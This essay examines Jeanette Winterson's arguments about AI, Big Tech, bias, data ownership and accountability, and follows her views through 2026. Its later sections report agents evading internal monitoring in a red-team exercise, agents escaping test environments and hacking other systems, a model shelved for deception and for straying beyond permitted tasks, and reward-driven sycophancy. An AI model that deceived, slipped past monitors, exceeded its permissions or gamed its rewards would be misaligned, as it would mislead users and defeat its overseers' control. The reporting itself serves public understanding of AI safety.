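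Bias matters more when ownership is concentrated. A biased hiring program can turn women away from every company that buys it, far more than one prejudiced manager could, and they may never find out why. Winterson's feminism therefore supports her case against Big Tech, in which a small group chooses the training examples and the products that affect everyone else.

Winterson's remedy is to bring more women, people of colour and humanities graduates into tech. They might well notice problems that a group of similar men would miss, but hiring them would not change who owns a company or how it earns its money. Sheryl Sandberg was Facebook's second most powerful executive from 2008 to 2022, and its advertising business grew enormously in those years. A more varied staff would probably build a fairer recruiting tool, but would be less likely to persuade a company to stop collecting data that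 its profits depend on.

### Law, accountability and cooperation

Winterson turns to the law for a remedy. Koning says that Winterson moves from the history of workers' rights to Big Tech's profits during the Covid-19 pandemic, and argues that companies "should be forced to be more responsible". "Forced" matters because many people in the industry already promise to behave well. Winterson mentions the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body founded in 2018 to make data and AI work for society as a whole. Allington accepts that many groups share this aim, but he finds that frightening rather than comforting, since Big Tech carries on regardless.

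Koning adds that Winterson has as many questions as answers about a new economy, and offers principles more than a programme. Keane is harsher, quoting her line "Accountability matters" and complaining that she leaves the procedures for achieving it "altogether fuzzy". He also finds only a fleeting recognition of democracy in the book. He is right about the procedures. Accountability requires someone who must explain a decision, someone else with the right to demand the explanation, and a penalty if it isn't good enough. The Factory Act of 1833 worked better than the earlier acts because it appointed inspectors to demand explanations. Winterson could have used her own comparison to ask who should inspect an algorithm and what they should be allowed to see.

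Keane extends his complaint about the evil "in our hearts" to the word "humans", which he calls empty in this context because powerful states and companies such as Google and Alibaba decide how AI develops. The complaint is much fairer to the book's conclusions than to the book as a whole. Winterson names Amazon, Google and Facebook, accuses them of extracting wealth and wants the law to restrain them. She also has a reason to talk about human nature, since new owners could be as greedy as the old ones. But she moves between blaming companies and blaming human nature without saying how the two explanations fit together, even though few greedy people control a company with two billion users.

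More broadly, Winterson hopes to replace competition with cooperation. Publishers Weekly calls this central to her thinking, and The Loom With View's *12 BYTES, How We Got Here, Where We Might Go Next* quotes her pun that the future is about "co-operating systems". Allington asks how people are supposed to achieve this, beyond programming AI to be compassionate and hoping that it complies. Winterson argues that connected machines will teach people to think of themselves as connected, and that new stories can change what people believe is possible. On the point about stories, Allington replies that Mark Zuckerberg's are powerful too.

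Her slogan also conflicts with the case for breaking up monopolies. If Doctorow is right that a few dominant companies can easily agree on the laws they want, they already cooperate too well, and the public would benefit from more competition between them. Cooperation makes better sense as advice to users and workers. In 1844, for example, weavers and other tradesmen in Rochdale, Lancashire, opened a shop owned by its customers and helped to start the modern cooperative movement.

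People have proposed similar arrangements for data. Gershon describes MIDATA, a non-profit Swiss cooperative whose members store records ranging from blood tests to debit card purchases and decide who may use them, such as medical researchers. Posner and Weyl suggest a union for users. Members would reach Facebook through the union's platform, and the union could cut off access if the company refused to pay a reasonable price. During such a strike, Facebook would lose both the members' data and an audience for its advertisements. Posner and Weyl add that people would be embarrassed to break the strike if all their friends had joined it. But until most of those friends join, each new member risks losing touch with the rest. Still, both schemes give Allington a more practical answer than waiting for a kinder machine.

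### Crawford's atlas and Winterson's optimism

Allington compares *12 Bytes* with *Atlas of AI* (2021), by the Australian scholar Kate Crawford. Both books take a very wide view, but Crawford's is more theoretical and engages more rigorously with its sources, while Winterson allows herself to speculate. Crawford describes the mines, power stations and badly paid workers that AI relies on. One of her examples is an artificial lake of toxic black mud in Inner Mongolia, the waste from a mine with almost 70 per cent of the world's reserves of rare earth minerals. She argues that AI systems mainly benefit the states, institutions and companies they serve.

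This fills a gap in Winterson's case against Big Tech. She does call the social, psychological and environmental harm of progress "immense", but her main victims are users, who at least get something in return. People who live beside the lake are harmed whether or not they have ever opened Facebook, which makes them more like the people who breathed the smoke of the mill towns. Allington imagines the two books bound in a single volume. Each would benefit, because Crawford would supply the evidence about supply chains and Winterson would supply a reason to want the technology at all.

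Thomas-Corr finds that reason the hardest to believe. She argues that Winterson gives enough examples of technology companies behaving "greedily, unethically and dimly" to cast serious doubt on her own optimism. Winterson could reply that her optimism is conditional, since she expects good results only if people change who controls AI and what it is for. On that reading, she can treat the misconduct as a reason to pass laws without giving up her optimism.

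Thomas-Corr and Keane both countered Winterson's hopes with low estimates of AI's abilities that are now out of date. As late as October 2025, Keane said AI tools "can't think" and dismissed as nonsense the prediction that they would soon discover new knowledge. They have since done so, most clearly in mathematics. This supports Winterson's claim that AI would matter enormously, but also makes Thomas-Corr's point about the companies more pressing. Winterson hopes AGI will have no interest in owning things and so will not share its makers' greed. Yet if the companies she describes build it, they will choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward, and she gives no good reason to think they will choose against their own interests.

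## Winterson's views after ChatGPT and the events that test them, 2022 to 2026

In October 2023, a Manchester arts centre opened with a stage version of *The Matrix*, the films in which machines have enslaved humanity. Winterson's essay for the programme, *The Future of Us*, returned to the question of what AI learns from its makers. She argued that a machine has no bias of its own, and that bias comes from the data and from "the goals we set for the machines". Adding goals improved her argument, since a company can remove every prejudice from its data and still give a system the goal of keeping lonely people talking for as long as possible.

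She also remarked that removing humans would solve most of the planet's problems: "Don't blame the machines if they do just that." So she thought AI could do harm, but she would blame people even for a massacre that machines carried out. That view is coherent, but people would still need to know how to stop the machines.

Winterson had complained about ownership before ChatGPT. ArtsJournal's *Jeanette Winterson Is Worried About AI* (2019) quotes her telling the Guardian that by the time most people might benefit from a technology, it will have changed and "the rich will control it completely". ChatGPT fits only half of this prediction. A few rich companies and investors controlled it, but OpenAI made the basic version free, and within a year 100 million people were using it every week.

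### "While it is in our control"

In her December 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Winterson said she wanted to get the conversation about AI "away from the tech bros and into the mainstream". "Tech bros" is her name for the wealthy men who run the industry. The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that November was a good example of the secrecy she complained about. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within a week, and the public learned very little about what he had supposedly hidden.

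In this interview she said she feared humans and not technology, but she also urged people to use AI "while it is in our control". Her second remark implies a time limit, after which new owners might be no more able to control the machines than the old ones. Replacing the owners or restraining them by law might then not remove the danger. She had hinted at this in *12 Bytes*, but by 2023 she was giving it as a reason to hurry.

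Winterson thinks people and AI should respond to the danger by cooperating. She told the newspaper that thinking of "us versus them" is useless. She may be right, but people can only cooperate safely with an AI system if they can tell whether it is doing the same.

She worries less about AI fooling people into affection. In Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson* (January 2025), she said that all present AI is a tool, but that people will grow attached to anything that seems to talk back, as children do to teddy bears. She wasn't sure it mattered whether the machine cared, since people are often wrong about who loves them. Unlike a teddy bear, though, a chatbot sends what people tell it to a company, and if they trust it, it could also change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla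 found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by only 1 point.

### Paying artists

In March 2025 Altman published a short story about grief that an unreleased OpenAI model had written. Many writers were scornful, but Winterson (2025) praised the story in *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*. In the same article, she attacked the industry for taking writers' work to train AI. "Pay artists. It really is that simple," she wrote, pointing out that technology companies already pay lawyers and lobbyists.

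This extends her earlier complaint about data extraction. In 2021 she was mostly concerned with the records people leave when they search, shop or chat. Companies were now also using books that authors had written for a living. The case for payment is stronger for books, because a novel takes years of deliberate work and novelists don't usually get a free service in return, as people who use a search engine do.

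Payment has turned out to be more complicated than she suggested. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was for piracy; the judge had already ruled that training AI on books the company had bought lawfully was "fair use" under American copyright law. Under that ruling, a company could buy one copy of a novel, train a model on it and owe the author only the royalty on that sale. Winterson is right that the companies can afford to pay, but they may not have to unless legislators change the law.

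### The priesthood and the passive consumers

Winterson explained her later views most fully in a conversation with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. Sydney Writers' Festival recorded it in May 2025, according to its *The Art and Science of AI*. In the transcript, UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*, she called AI's developers "a high priesthood of a few males" and said that "the rest of us are the passive consumers of the product". She also said that even experts like Walsh no longer knew what Altman was doing.

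Walsh was only "a little bit" worried. About 10,000 people have a doctorate in AI, he said, so it is still possible to know most of them, and they still exchange ideas. He said that ChatGPT was "not that secret" and that he could recreate it himself, but that he lacked Altman's billions of dollars.

Walsh had recent evidence on his side. Four months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public system on many tests, and had published an account of its training. But Winterson was also asking about things that a general understanding of how to build a chatbot doesn't cover, such as what a particular company has built, what data it used and what went wrong in testing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to reveal even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Walsh's reply also leaves the priesthood in place, because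 if the knowledge costs billions to use, only a few can use it.

Winterson then complained that people had been trying to get governments to legislate against Big Tech "for forever". Her example was an 11-year-old watching violent pornography before school. Walsh rightly thought politicians were waking up. Australia had already passed a law barring children under 16 from having social media accounts, which took effect that December, and Britain began enforcing age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. But both measures came more than 15 years after the first iPhone, the sort of delay Winterson objects to.

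Winterson and Walsh also discussed why chatbots invent answers. Winterson called it "machinesplaining", after men who explain things they know nothing about. Walsh agreed that a chatbot could express uncertainty, and that its confidence was "a design choice". The example is useful because the invented answers look like a fault in the machine but result partly from what its makers chose to reward.

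Winterson had little patience with aligning AI with human values. Pointing to the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, she asked, "what values?" She preferred to bring in AI "to do it a bit differently", since a machine "can't be bribed with yachts". Later she said of AI, "We can't control it", and asked how people might influence it instead. In context, she seems to have meant that nobody can stop AI from arriving, not that it had already escaped human control. Even so, she had moved some way from her earlier advice to use it while it was under control.

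### From optimism to the City of Brass

Winterson joked in Sydney that her optimism was a mental illness. She sounded less cheerful in Shelf Life's *Jeanette Winterson on ghosts, tech bros, and what her success taught her*, a podcast interview from around the fortieth anniversary of *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*. The interviewer asked her a question from one of her own talks, whether humans are smart enough to survive how smart they are. She said "No", then added that she was still an optimist. She still worried about "the human part of the bargain", above all greed and a taste for war. She also complained that the people running technology companies know nothing about history, philosophy or religion.

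In the same interview she changed her comparison with the cotton mills. She recalled Friedrich Engels, who saw Manchester's factories in the 1840s, describing what happens when men treat each other "only as useful objects". She said that with AI they treat each other as useless objects, and she accused the investor Peter Thiel and people like him of trying "to put everybody out of work". This partly repairs the weakest part of her history, since mill owners still needed workers. In Sydney she mentioned a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a way to share the gains from AI.

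*One Aladdin Two Lamps* came out in Britain in November 2025 and in the United States in January 2026. In it, Winterson mixes memoir, political argument and retellings of the *One Thousand and One Nights*. In one tale, travellers find a magnificent city full of corpses. Lawford (2025), in *Jeanette Winterson’s thousand and one yawns*, quotes her explanation that the tale is about AI, cryptocurrency, greed and Big Tech, among other things, and that "We are living in the City of Brass". Lawford found such interruptions to the stories banal, and thought the ideas in *Frankissstein* had been much fresher.

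The sharper remarks in *One Aladdin Two Lamps* are about attention. Woodward's review quotes Winterson's attack on social media's "weapons of mass distraction", which she says make it harder to settle into a demanding text and so to notice one's own inner life. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that she calls phone addiction "a miserable way to live". In 2021 she had described distraction mainly as a way to collect more data and sell more things. In the new book the loss of attention is itself a harm, and would remain one even if the companies deleted all their data. Henry (2025) writes in an account of the book's launch that Winterson does not deny that AI has its uses, but warns about what relying on algorithms does to creative thinking.

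Winterson's main beliefs changed little between 2021 and 2025. She still thought that AI might be humanity's next evolutionary step and that greedy people were the biggest obstacle. But by 2025 she was criticizing the men who build AI as well as the companies that collect data, and she was more doubtful that people would act in time.

### Three trillion dollars and a free download

Spending on AI supports Winterson's claim that very few people control it. *Age of the tech empires* (2026), an introduction to an interview with the journalist Karen Hao in Griffith Review, reports that by September 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner, Alphabet, had spent more on AI than the American government had on education, jobs and social services combined. A year later the sums were much larger. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), in The Next Web, reports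 Bloomberg's count of future spending by those four companies and Oracle, which rents out computing power. For comparison, the British economy produces around $4 trillion a year. The count includes some items unrelated to AI, and leases of up to 30 years mean the companies won't spend it all soon, but only a few governments could match it.

It is harder to say that these companies control the models. Developers of an "open-weight" model publish its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest public models from American companies.

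This matters for data as well as for power. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its patients' questions to OpenAI. But the largest models are far too big for a home computer, so most people would have to run them on someone else's machine and trust its owner. Free models also depend on a few rich companies finding it worthwhile to give them away. The Chinese technology giant Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors, and in November 2026 it launched its own best model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.

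Openness also carries a risk that Winterson does not discuss, so taking AI away from a small group of men doesn't always make it safer. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test. Once its weights were public, the company could not withdraw the model from anyone who misused it.

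### Inspectors by invitation

Winterson's complaint about secrecy was fairer in 2023 than it is now. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

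Such access has already been useful. Two researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running software. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways agents could avoid the monitoring. OpenAI had also not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out actions and developers reward the good ones. It now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

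Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is flattering, because bank examiners answer to a public regulator and a bank can't refuse them. METR's staff are closer to factory inspectors invited in by a mill owner. They may be honest and well informed, but Anthropic can stop inviting them.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with Alphabet's 2025 sales, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. These powers supply some of the procedures for accountability that Keane complained Winterson had left vague. They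 also came less than four years after ChatGPT, whereas mills had no effective inspectors until 62 years after Arkwright's first factory.

The Commission has yet to show that it will use them. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's inspectors can't examine the laboratory where a model may first do harm, only the model once it is on sale.

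### The model OpenAI held back

Those escapes and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra are awkward for someone who fears only humans. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model showed increased deception and was hard to keep within the tasks it had permission to do.

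No greedy owner had asked for a model that deceives its own developers. OpenAI also gave up sales by holding the model back, which counts against the idea that companies always put profit first. But the company had selfish reasons for caution too, since customers won't keep paying for an agent that lies to them. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A less careful company, or OpenAI when it was shorter of money, might have decided differently.

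Still, the company shares the blame for what its model does, because its choices in training shape the model's behaviour. Developers cannot write down everything they mean by good behaviour, so they reward something they can measure, such as a finished task or a user's approval. The model then becomes better at earning the reward, whether or not it does what they meant. If a test checks only that a program runs, for example, a model may learn to make it appear to run. Competition encourages the company to choose cheap measures and spend less time looking for such tricks.

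OpenAI had shown how this happens only weeks before Winterson spoke in Sydney. In April 2025 it updated ChatGPT, found that the chatbot had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company had trained ChatGPT to tell users what they wanted to hear, much as Facebook's feed had learned to show people whatever kept them scrolling.

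Winterson's remark about "the goals we set" describes this problem well. She also hopes that AI will be better than people because nobody can bribe it with yachts, but a model can deceive someone without being greedy if deception earned rewards in training. Her question about whose values AI should have is a good one, but answering it wouldn't remove the need for alignment. Even if people agreed on kinder values than their own, they would have to train a machine to follow those values and then check that it wasn't pretending.
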